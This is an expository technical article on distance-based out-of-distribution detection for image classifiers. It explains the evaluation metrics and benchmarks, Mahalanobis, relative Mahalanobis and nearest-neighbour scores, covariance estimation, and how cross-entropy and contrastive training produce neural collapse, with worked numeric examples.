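# How training with class labels shapes embeddings for distance-based outlier detection, and what plots of them can show

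## Embeddings, outliers and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model learned in training. Ordinary classifiers cannot do this on their own. Suppose a neural network that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into six types is given a satellite photograph of farmland. It still outputs one of the six types, possibly with a high probability. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) uses a satellite image shown to a tissue classifier as its example of an input from a different visual domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more ordinary mix-up, in which chest X-rays reach a pathology classifier because someone mislabelled the data.

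Many outlier detectors use a network that maps each input to a vector, and they flag an input if its vector lies far from those of the training data. Whether this works depends on how training has arranged the vectors.

### From image to embedding

An image classifier consists of an encoder and a linear head. The encoder h turns the input x into a vector of D numbers, and the head uses that vector to compute one number per class, Wh + b, in the notation of *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). The vector is the embedding, and its entries are features. They are often called "penultimate-layer" or "pre-logit" features because they come from the layer just before the class outputs. D is usually large, for example 2,048 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature,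 and 1,024 for SwinV2-B, a newer transformer.

The softmax function converts the head's outputs, called logits, into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(logit c) divided by the sum of exp(logit k) over all classes k, so the probabilities always add up to one across the known classes. Even for a satellite photograph, the model must divide the whole probability among tissue types. Uniformly low logits make no difference, because subtracting 10 from all six leaves every probability unchanged. Training doesn't add a "none of these" option either, because every training image has one of the known labels and the loss falls only as the probability of that label rises.

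Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives an image of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, the model may confidently label it as one of them, although it looks like neither. The researchers conclude that no rule based on distance from the training embeddings can be fully reliable for detecting inputs from a different source, because being far from those embeddings and coming from a different source are different properties. How close a particular model comes to this limit has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between models.

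### What counts as an outlier

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from another source or from an unseen class. For image classifiers, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines an image as OOD if its true class is not among the training classes. A blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a model trained to recognize dogs, even if its pixels are unusual.

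They also give a formal definition, in which a source is OOD if nearly all its probability falls in a region where the training source has almost none. The region consists of image-label pairs, so two sources with no label in common satisfy the definition even when their images look alike. The definition specifies which inputs a detector should flag, but it does not guarantee that anything in the image, let alone in the embedding, distinguishes them from training inputs.

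Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. For the colon classifier, an image of a seventh tissue type taken with the same microscope is near-OOD, and an image of a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a detection score, for instance the distance to the closest training embedding, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Some papers negate the distance and flag low scores instead, which is equivalent. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more outliers, so researchers need measures that make detectors comparable.

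Outlier detection is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers flagged against the share of in-distribution (ID) inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random outlier scores as more unusual than a random ID input. Suppose four ID images lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the training data, and three outliers lie at 3.5, 5 and 6. There are 12 ways to pair an outlier with an ID image. The outliers at 5 and 6 are farther out than all four ID images, and the outlier at 3.5 is farther out than three of them, so 11 of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered. The AUROC is therefore 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Squaring every distance would not change this result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the distances.

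FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes performance at a single threshold. In its common form, it is the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID images, the detector has to accept all four, since three would be 75%. The threshold is therefore just above 4, so the detector also accepts the outlier at 3.5, and FPR95 is one in three, or 33%.

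Other authors reverse the roles by treating the outlier as the "positive" case. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then measure the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. On the same seven distances, the threshold must drop to 3.5 to catch all three outliers. The detector then wrongly flags the ID image at 4, which is one of the four ID images, or 25%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces both versions through papers that cite one another without specifying which they use. Müller and Hein (2025) hold ID acceptance at 95% in *Mahalanobis++*, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, as do Yang and colleagues (2026).

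The two forms can give very different numbers. If 94 of 100 outliers lie beyond every ID input and the other six sit at the median ID distance, the common form gives 6% and the reversed form gives about 50%. The reversed figure is higher because catching a 95th outlier means lowering the threshold to the median ID distance. The reversed form depends mostly on a few hard outliers, while the common form depends mostly on a few odd ID inputs.

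Yang and colleagues used the OpenOOD software in 2025 to evaluate an actual colon classifier, a ResNet-50, and their results follow the reversed convention. When images with a low top-class probability were flagged, catching 95% of a set of texture photographs meant also flagging 96.1% of the genuine tissue images. Using nearest-neighbour distance in the embedding instead reduced that to 17.8%. The same distance rule still flagged 26.7% of tissue images when catching 95% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like colon tissue.

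### The usual test sets

Most image studies take their ID and OOD data from OpenOOD, a shared collection of datasets and evaluation code. A model trains on one dataset and then has to distinguish that dataset's test images from images in several others.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
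| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four sets |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes), or its 200-class subset ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard (980 further ImageNet-21K categories), NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images) | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

These pairings remain standard. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses them, as does *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026), which reports AUROC but not FPR95.

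"Near" means different things in different rows. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outliers by content, counting pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its outlier sets by how hard they were for existing detectors to identify. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were chosen. In their 2023 results, nearest-neighbour distance on a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.711 on ImageNet's near group and 0.902 on its far group. On CIFAR-100, the outliers that looked more like the training images were not always harder to detect. Using a ResNet-18's top-class probability as the score gave an AUROC of 0.803 on near outliers and 0.778 on far ones.

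Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use measured distances instead of fixed labels. For each ID dataset, they cluster the outlier sets into near, mid and far groups using the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Images of house numbers are mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for Tiny ImageNet, so how near an outlier set is also depends on the ID dataset.

Some of the outlier sets are also not entirely clean. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examines an older ImageNet protocol with four supposedly far-OOD sources, and finds the same photograph of an igloo in both the outlier set Places and ImageNet's validation set. It also scores each image by its similarity to the closest of 25,000 ImageNet images in CLIP's embedding. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, this rule accepts between 93.7% and 99.3% of the outliers, while random guessing would accept 95%.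 This result covers only one scoring rule in one embedding. The ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.902 also used nearest neighbours and was tested on a far group that included two of the same four sources, but it was trained with ImageNet's labels and compared each image with a much larger training set.

ID data can also contain outliers. A recent relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images left 2,597 without a class. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked each of these and found that 962 did show one of the thousand classes, 655 clearly showed something else, and the rest were too ambiguous to call. The 655 are an unusually hard test because they were collected in the same way as the ID images, so a detector cannot exploit a difference in source. No combination of classifier and detector achieved an FPR95, in its common form, below 51%.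 The best figure among supervised detectors was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, so a detector that scores well on the standard near-OOD sets can still miss many harder outliers.

### Spread within and between classes

Explanations of why a detector succeeds usually depend on how the training embeddings are spread out. The class mean μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and the overall mean μ is the average embedding of all training inputs. The covariance matrix describes how the embeddings vary around a mean. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each feature, and its other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The matrix also determines the variance along any direction in the space.

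An embedding z of class c deviates from the overall mean in two steps, from z to its class mean and from the class mean to the overall mean:

z − μ = (z − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ)

Within each class the deviations z − μ_c average to zero, so the cross terms vanish when one averages the products, and the total covariance splits exactly into two parts:

total covariance = within-class scatter + between-class scatter

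The within-class scatter is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs. The between-class scatter is the sum over classes of p_c(μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ, where p_c is the share of inputs in class c. For example, suppose a single feature has the values 1 and 3 in one class and 7 and 9 in another. The class means μ_c are 2 and 8, and the overall mean μ is 5. The within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 9, which add up to the total variance of 10.

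In that example, a tenth of the variance lies within classes. In trained networks, the share varies widely. Yang and colleagues measured at most 0.07 for a ResNet-50 trained on images of colon tissue and 0.895 for one trained on photographs of rocks.

The between-class part is also confined to a few directions. Because μ is the weighted average of the class means, the weighted deviations p_c(μ_c − μ) add up to zero, so the last one is determined by the others. The C class means therefore differ along at most C − 1 directions. For example, two means lie on a line and three lie in a plane. With six tissue types in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the class means differ along at most five directions. All variation along the remaining 2,043 or more directions is within-class, and an outlier may differ from the training data along any of them.

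Researchers disagree about how this geometry affects detection. Some design training so that each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, expecting outliers to land in the gaps. Müller and Hein cite CIDER, a 2023 contrastive method that spreads the classes over a sphere, as an example. Yang and colleagues hold that label training suppresses the directions in which outliers differ from the training data, most severely near neural collapse, the state in which each class shrinks towards a point. Müller and Hein trace many failures to the lengths of the embeddings and to unequal spread across classes. Both distort the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by its variation in the training data. These claims often come with two-dimensional plots, usually made with the projection methods t-SNE or UMAP. It is a separate question whether a visible gap between outliers and training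 data in such a plot indicates how well the detector works in the full space.

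## How distance rules score an input

A distance rule first stores a summary of the trained network's embeddings of the training images, such as the mean of each class. It then measures how far a new embedding z lies from that summary. Neither step changes the network, so researchers can apply several rules to the same embeddings, and different rules often flag different inputs as unusual.

In an example with two features, two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (10, 0). Within each class, the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance diag(4, 0.25), so the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Each class forms a thin ellipse, elongated towards the other class. The test embedding A = (4, 0) lies between the two class means, and B = (0, 2) lies beside the first class.

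### Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean

The simplest rule stores the class means μ_c and takes the straight-line distance to the closest one:

Euclidean score = min over c of ‖z − μ_c‖

A is 4 from the first mean and 6 from the second, so it scores 4. B scores 2. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 3.9, so the detector flags A and accepts B.

That result doesn't account for the shape of the classes. About one ID input in 22 deviates from its class mean by 4 or more along the first feature, while only about one in 16,000 deviates by 2 or more along the second. A deviation like B's is therefore much rarer, but Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) note in *ReMaD* that the rule assumes spherical clusters. It also works best when all classes are about equally spread out, because it applies the same threshold everywhere.

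### Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a rule that takes the shape into account:

1. Compute the mean μ_c of each class.
2. Subtract from every training embedding the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these deviations together. This is the within-class scatter.
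3. Score a new embedding by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean.

Mahalanobis score = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Most papers leave the distance squared. In the example, A scores 4²/4 = 4 and B scores 2²/0.25 = 16. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 6, so this detector accepts A and flags B.

Rewriting the formula direction by direction shows where the reversal comes from. The matrix Σ has D eigenvectors v_1, …, v_D, which are perpendicular directions along which the deviations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λ_j is the variance along v_j. Inverting Σ keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each λ_j with 1/λ_j. The squared distance is then a sum:

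(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = (v_1ᵀ(z − μ_c))²/λ_1 + … + (v_Dᵀ(z − μ_c))²/λ_D

Each term is the number of standard deviations between z and the class mean along one direction, squared. Whitening divides the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation, which turns the ellipses into circles. The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance in the whitened space.

A deviation of one unit adds 1/λ_j to the score. In the example, that is 0.25 along the first feature and 4 along the second, or 16 times as much. Low-variance directions count most because ID embeddings vary little along them, so even a small deviation is unusual. Whether this weighting helps depends on the model. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the error rate using only some of the eigenvectors. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K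 did best mainly with the low-variance ones, while some other models came close to their best with a few high-variance ones. Bolluyt and Comaniciu warn that near-zero eigenvalues also magnify noise, and they discard those directions before measuring distance.

The rule models each class as a Gaussian and gives all classes the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justified this by a link to the softmax. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class and cancels out of the class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, which gives a softmax over a linear head. They concluded that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might also be Gaussian. This argument makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because other distributions can produce the same linear head.

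Direct tests have contradicted the assumption that each class's embeddings are normally distributed with a covariance shared by all classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard normality test on the embeddings of each class and rejected normality. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariances of ImageNet's thousand classes in a vision transformer's embedding space and found that they differed by more than sampling error would explain.

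A distance score can rank inputs well even when its model of the embeddings is wrong. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as outliers. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the top-class probability. Slightly perturbing each input and adding scores from earlier layers raised the AUROC to 0.991. Müller and Hein note, though, that the field has since moved to using only the final embedding.

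### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD inputs. Their fix adds one Gaussian, fitted to all the ID embeddings without regard to class. It has the overall mean μ and the total covariance Σ₀, and its squared distance is subtracted from the distance to each class:

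relative score = min over c of [(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ)]

In the example, the overall mean is (5, 0). Each class mean is 5 away from it along the first feature, which adds a between-class variance of 25 to the within-class variance of 4, so the total covariance is diag(29, 0.25). The squared distance to the global Gaussian is 1/29 ≈ 0.03 for A and 25/29 + 16 ≈ 16.86 for B. Subtracting these from the squared distances to the nearest class, 4 and 16, gives about 3.97 for A and −0.86 for B, so the order reverses again. With a threshold of about 2.8, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector flags A and accepts B.

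B has the same relative score as the class mean (0, 0), because its deviation along the second feature added 16 to both distances and the subtraction removed it. Even if B lay 200 units out along that feature, its relative score would not change.

The same cancellation happens with any number of features. After whitening, the between-class part of the total covariance is zero in every direction along which the class means agree. The class Gaussian and the global Gaussian have the same mean and variance along those directions, so their terms cancel. Only the remaining directions, at most C − 1 of them, can affect the relative score.

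Ren and colleagues argue that the other directions mostly add noise. They simulated two classes with 1,024 features, means of −1 and 1 on the first feature, and a standard deviation of 0.25 on every feature. They centred the outliers at −3 and 3 on the first feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds about 64 to the squared distance. But an ordinary ID input already has a squared distance of about 1,024, give or take 45, because each feature contributes about 1. This random variation hid much of the difference, so Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83, while the relative score separated outliers from ID inputs perfectly.

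Their experiment with real images showed a similar pattern. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 outliers stood out along the 120 eigenvectors with the largest variances and looked like ID images along the rest. The relative score raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

Relative Mahalanobis distance improves most on plain Mahalanobis distance when the network was not trained on the ID labels. Ren and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to detect requests that a dialogue system could not handle. Without fine-tuning, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the labelled requests, the AUROC was 0.979 with the plain distance and 0.976 with the relative one. Janiak and colleagues later found that, on ImageNet too, models without ImageNet fine-tuning tended to gain most.

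Apart from a constant, the relative score is −2 times the logarithm of the ratio between the density of z under the best-fitting class and its density under the global Gaussian. A high score means that even the best-fitting class describes the embedding poorly compared with the global Gaussian. Linderman and colleagues connect the relative score to a Bayesian mixture model in which an input always has some probability of belonging to a new class. They prove that the relative score nearly agrees with the mixture model's score when the classes share a covariance, the class means are spread widely relative to that covariance, and each class has many examples.

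So the relative rule still assumes a shared covariance, and it also assumes that outliers differ from the training data along directions that separate the known classes. An outlier like B violates the second assumption.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian model and compared each input with individual training embeddings:

1. Divide every training embedding by its length, and store the results.
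2. Divide the new embedding by its length as well.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest as the score.

nearest-neighbour score = ‖z/‖z‖ − z₍k₎‖, where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored embedding

The threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. Validation gave k values of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Rescaling embeddings to unit length matters because, in the networks tested, ID embeddings were longer than those of outliers, which made the raw distances between ID inputs large.

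Suppose each class in the example has 500 training points and k is 10. Rescaling moves both A and the second class mean to (1, 0), so A lands among the second class's points, and its tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.001 away. B moves to (0, 1), a direction with few training points, and its tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.25 away. The rule therefore ranks B as more unusual. It would also do so on the raw coordinates, where the distances are about 0.55 for A and 1.3 for B. Few training points lie beside the narrow ellipse, and the rule accounts for this without estimating a covariance.

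The distance r from an embedding z to its k-th nearest training point gives an estimate of density. If n training points lie on a unit sphere in m dimensions, the estimated density at z is proportional to k/(n r^(m−1)), so a larger distance means a lower density. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding r is equivalent to thresholding an estimated probability of being ID, provided that outliers are spread evenly over the region where ID density is low. The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but it treats a given distance as equally unusual everywhere, so inputs from a class with widely scattered embeddings are more likely to be flagged.

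Storing a large training set was not a serious obstacle for nearest-neighbour scoring. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, keeping a random 1% of the embeddings and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 changed the average share of outliers accepted (FPR95 in its common form) from 54.7% to 54.3%. Mahalanobis distance on the same network accepted 87.4%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where nearest neighbours averaged 29.2% and Mahalanobis distance 37.9%, and Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers, with 9.2% against 28.0%. Müller and Hein later reversed the ImageNet ranking by rescaling embeddings to unit length before fitting the Mahalanobis distance, as the nearest-neighbour method already did.

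### Estimating a covariance from too few samples

Both Mahalanobis rules need the inverse of a covariance matrix, and with 2,048 features that matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. When the sample is small, the estimated eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) describes this spread with the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about the eigenvalues of large random matrices. For 2,000 uncorrelated features with variance 1, the law predicts that eigenvalues estimated from 5,000 samples will fall between about 0.14 and 2.7. Inverting the matrix divides by these eigenvalues, so a direction with an estimate of 0.14 gets roughly seven times its proper weight because the training sample happened to vary little along it.

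New in-distribution (ID) inputs land too far from the fitted Gaussian on average, because the fit also captures chance variation in the training points. In D dimensions, the training points have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of exactly D from the Gaussian fitted to them. For a new point drawn from the same underlying Gaussian as the training points, the expected value is D(n + 1)/(n − D − 2), where n is the number of training points. With D = 2,000, this is about 3,340 for n = 5,000 and about 2,220 for n = 20,000.

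Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated a smaller and a larger training sample. The smaller one corresponds to fitting a separate covariance to each CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-101. Outliers could be distinguished from new in-distribution (ID) data only if their unsquared distance exceeded about 62 with the smaller sample, or about 50 with the larger. A threshold set on the training points would reject far too many ordinary inputs. Setting it on held-out ID data fixes that, but the scores of nearby outliers still overlap with the inflated scores of new ID data.

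A covariance matrix estimated from n points has variance in at most n − 1 directions, so it has no inverse when n is no larger than the number of features. Software then typically uses a pseudoinverse, which gives the remaining directions no weight. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 768 features on five sentences for each type of request, then varied only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC rose from 0.85 with 60 sentences to 0.99 with about 30,000, and most of the improvement came within the first 400.

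A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a spherical covariance of the same average variance:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α · (trace(Σ)/D) · I

Here I is the identity matrix, and the trace is the sum of the variances. Setting α = 0.1 in the two-class example changes diag(4, 0.25) to about diag(3.81, 0.44). A's squared distance rises from 4 to 4.2, and B's falls from 16 to 9.1. At α = 1 the rule ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance does. Talur and colleagues used α = 0.1 throughout, and the benefit faded as the sample grew:

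| Task | Sentences used for the covariance | AUROC, plain estimate | AUROC, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad request types | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS, 5 request types | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD, 12 request types | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| CLINC150, 150 request types | 750 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CLINC150, 150 request types | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Sharing one covariance among all classes also provides a larger sample for estimating it, which is the main reason to share it even when the classes differ. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so a separate covariance for each class would be singular in 2,048 dimensions, whereas the shared one is estimated from more than a million images. As a compromise, Linderman and colleagues give each class its own covariance but pull it towards the shared one, with a strength learned from the data. Even this could overfit high-dimensional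 embeddings, so they also built a version that keeps only the variance of each feature.

Estimating a covariance from more data does not always give better detection. On Maciejewski and colleagues' ResNet-101, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, a covariance shared by all classes gave an AUROC of 0.782. Separate class covariances gave 0.859, although each was estimated from a tenth of the data, and plain Euclidean distance gave 0.874. On a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against house numbers, Euclidean distance was the worst of the three at 0.752, while the shared covariance scored 0.818.

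Mahalanobis distance did poorly on Sun and colleagues' ImageNet network, with an AUROC of 0.555. Sampling error can't explain this result either. With 1.28 million training images and 2,048 features, the formula above shows that it inflates the squared distance of new inputs by only about 0.2%. The cause must be how the embeddings are arranged.

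## What training with class labels does to an embedding

Training adjusts the encoder to lower a loss that measures only how well the embeddings separate the labelled classes. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, but some detection methods use a supervised contrastive loss instead. With classes of equal size and long enough training, both losses move the training embeddings towards the same arrangement, in which each class shrinks to a point and the points are equally far apart.

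### How cross-entropy moves an embedding

For an image of class c, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_c, where p_c is the softmax probability of the correct class. The head has one weight vector w_k per class, and the logit of class k is the dot product of w_k and the embedding z, plus a bias. Training follows the negative gradient of the loss. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split that gradient into a pull and a push:

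movement of z ∝ (1 − p_c) w_c − Σ over k ≠ c of p_k w_k

The first term pulls the embedding towards the weight vector of its own class, and the second pushes it away from the weight vectors of the other classes, most strongly from those to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0), with no biases, and an image of the first class has the embedding (0, 1, 5). The logits are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so the probabilities are 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. The movement is 0.74w_1 − 0.63w_2 − 0.11w_3, or about (1.11, −0.45, 0). One step of that size moves the embedding to (1.11, 0.55, 5) and raises the probability of the correct class from 0.26 to 0.70.

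The third feature stays at 5 because all three weight vectors are zero there. More generally, the pull and the push have equal total weight, so the movement is a sum of terms p_k(w_c − w_k). It therefore lies in the space spanned by differences between weight vectors, which has at most C − 1 dimensions. The loss does not directly move an embedding in the remaining directions. The embedding can still change in those directions because training adjusts the encoder's parameters, which all images and features share. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also tends to shrink variation that does not help reduce the loss.

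The pull weakens as p_c approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so the classes keep tightening after the network classifies every training image correctly. A simplified model shows why they tighten towards single points. Hold the head fixed, treat each embedding as a free variable, and add a penalty on its length. Every image of class c then has the same function to minimise:

−log p_c(z) + (λ/2)‖z‖²

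This function is strictly convex, so it has only one lowest point, and the best position is the same for all images with the label c, however different they look. Hong and Ling (2023) point out in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* that this simplification, which theorists call the unconstrained feature model, ignores the network's depth and the dependence of the embedding on the input.

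### The supervised contrastive loss

Contrastive training compares embeddings with one another instead of with weight vectors. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, start from a batch of N labelled images and make two randomly altered versions of each, for example by cropping or recolouring. The encoder turns these 2N views into embeddings, and a small projection network maps each embedding to a shorter vector u of length 1. The loss for one view i, the anchor, is

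loss_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ over p in P(i) of log [ exp(u_i·u_p/τ) / Σ over a in A(i) of exp(u_i·u_a/τ) ]

- P(i) is the set of positives: every other view in the batch with the anchor's label. |P(i)| is their number, so the loss is an average over positives.
- u_i·u_p is the cosine of the angle between the anchor and a positive, since both have length 1. Raising it lowers the loss.
- A(i) contains every view except the anchor. The views in it with other labels are the negatives, and lowering their cosines with the anchor also lowers the loss.
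- τ is the temperature, a positive constant that Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1.

The temperature τ determines how much the loss concentrates on the closest negatives. If one negative has a cosine of 0.5 with the anchor and another has a cosine of 0, the first has exp(0.5/τ) times the weight of the second in the gradient. That is 1.6 times at τ = 1 and 148 times at τ = 0.1. At the lower temperature, almost all of the repulsion on the anchor comes from the negative it most resembles. Very low temperatures make training numerically unstable.

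Self-supervised contrastive training uses the same formula without labels. An anchor's only positive is the other view of the same image, and everything else in the batch is a negative. In a batch of 1,000 images from ten equally common classes, with two views of each image, an anchor has one positive and 1,998 negatives. With labels, it has 199 positives and 1,800 negatives. Self-supervised training pushes the embeddings of two different dog photographs apart, which trains the encoder to preserve differences between dogs. Supervised contrastive training pulls those embeddings together and so trains the encoder to remove the differences.

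On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classified 78.7% of test images correctly after supervised contrastive training, 78.2% after cross-entropy training, and 70.2% after SimCLR, a self-supervised method. To classify images with a contrastive encoder, Khosla and colleagues discarded the projection network and trained a linear head on the frozen embeddings. The loss acts on u, but the embedding comes from an earlier layer, so an arrangement that is optimal for u may not appear to the same degree in the embedding.

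### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens when cross-entropy training continues long after the training error has reached zero. They trained 480 networks of three convolutional types on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each dataset had equally many images per class. Training lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data, and for each pairing of dataset and network type they analysed the model with the best final test accuracy. Four properties emerged together, which they named neural collapse:

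| Property | End state | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class scatter vanishes | Every training embedding sits on its class mean | Within-class scatter relative to between-class scatter |
| Class means become equally spaced | The vectors μ_c − μ have equal lengths and equal angles | Variation in their lengths, and the gap between their cosines and −1/(C − 1) |
| Classifier weights align with class means | w_c is proportional to μ_c − μ | Distance between the two sets of vectors after rescaling |
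| The head acts as a nearest-mean rule | The predicted class is the one with the closest mean | Share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

All of these quantities fell towards zero during training. Test accuracy usually rose over the same period, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell in three of the 21 pairings. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) notes that researchers have since documented neural collapse in many other architectures and in large language models.

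The scatter measure misses some of the variation in the embeddings, which matters for outlier detection. It is the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ divided by the number of classes, C, where Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class scatter and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. For the single feature with a within-class variance of 1 and a between-class variance of 9, it is (1/9)/2, or about 0.06. Σ_B⁺ is zero in every direction along which the class means agree. With six classes, the measure covers only five directions, so it can be near zero even if the training embeddings still vary widely along the others.

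The alignment of the weights follows from the same pull and push, because the gradient also draws each w_k towards the embeddings of class k and away from all others. Suppose the classes have collapsed, each has n images, and the model gives every wrong class the same probability q. Then 1 − p_c = (C − 1)q, and the movement of w_k is

n(C − 1)q μ_k − nq Σ over j ≠ k of μ_j = nqC(μ_k − μ)

Each step thus adds a multiple of the centred class mean μ_k − μ to the weight vector, and weight decay gradually shrinks what was there before.

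*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes perfect collapse as rare in practice. It uses a relaxed version in which each embedding stays within a fixed radius of its class mean, with the radius less than half the distance between two means. How close a network comes to perfect collapse also depends on the data, as the contrast between Yang and colleagues' colon and rock classifiers showed.

### The angle between class means

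The cosine of −1/(C − 1) is a consequence of equal spacing. Write m_c = μ_c − μ for the centred class means. When the classes are equally large, these vectors add up to zero. Suppose they all have length R and every pair has the same cosine ρ. The squared length of their sum contains C terms equal to R² and C(C − 1) terms equal to R²ρ:

0 = ‖m_1 + … + m_C‖² = CR² + C(C − 1)R²ρ

Dividing by CR² gives 1 + (C − 1)ρ = 0, so ρ = −1/(C − 1).

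No arrangement of C vectors of equal length can separate every pair by more than the angle whose cosine is −1/(C − 1). The squared length of the vectors' sum is at least zero, so the average cosine over all pairs is at least −1/(C − 1). If one pair is separated by more than this angle, some other pair must be separated by less.

With three classes, the cosine between any two centred means is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. If R = 1, the centred means can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.73. The weight vectors in the earlier example point in the same three directions. With four classes, the centred means are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and the angle between any two is about 109 degrees. The angle is 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand, so with many classes the centred means are almost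 perpendicular.

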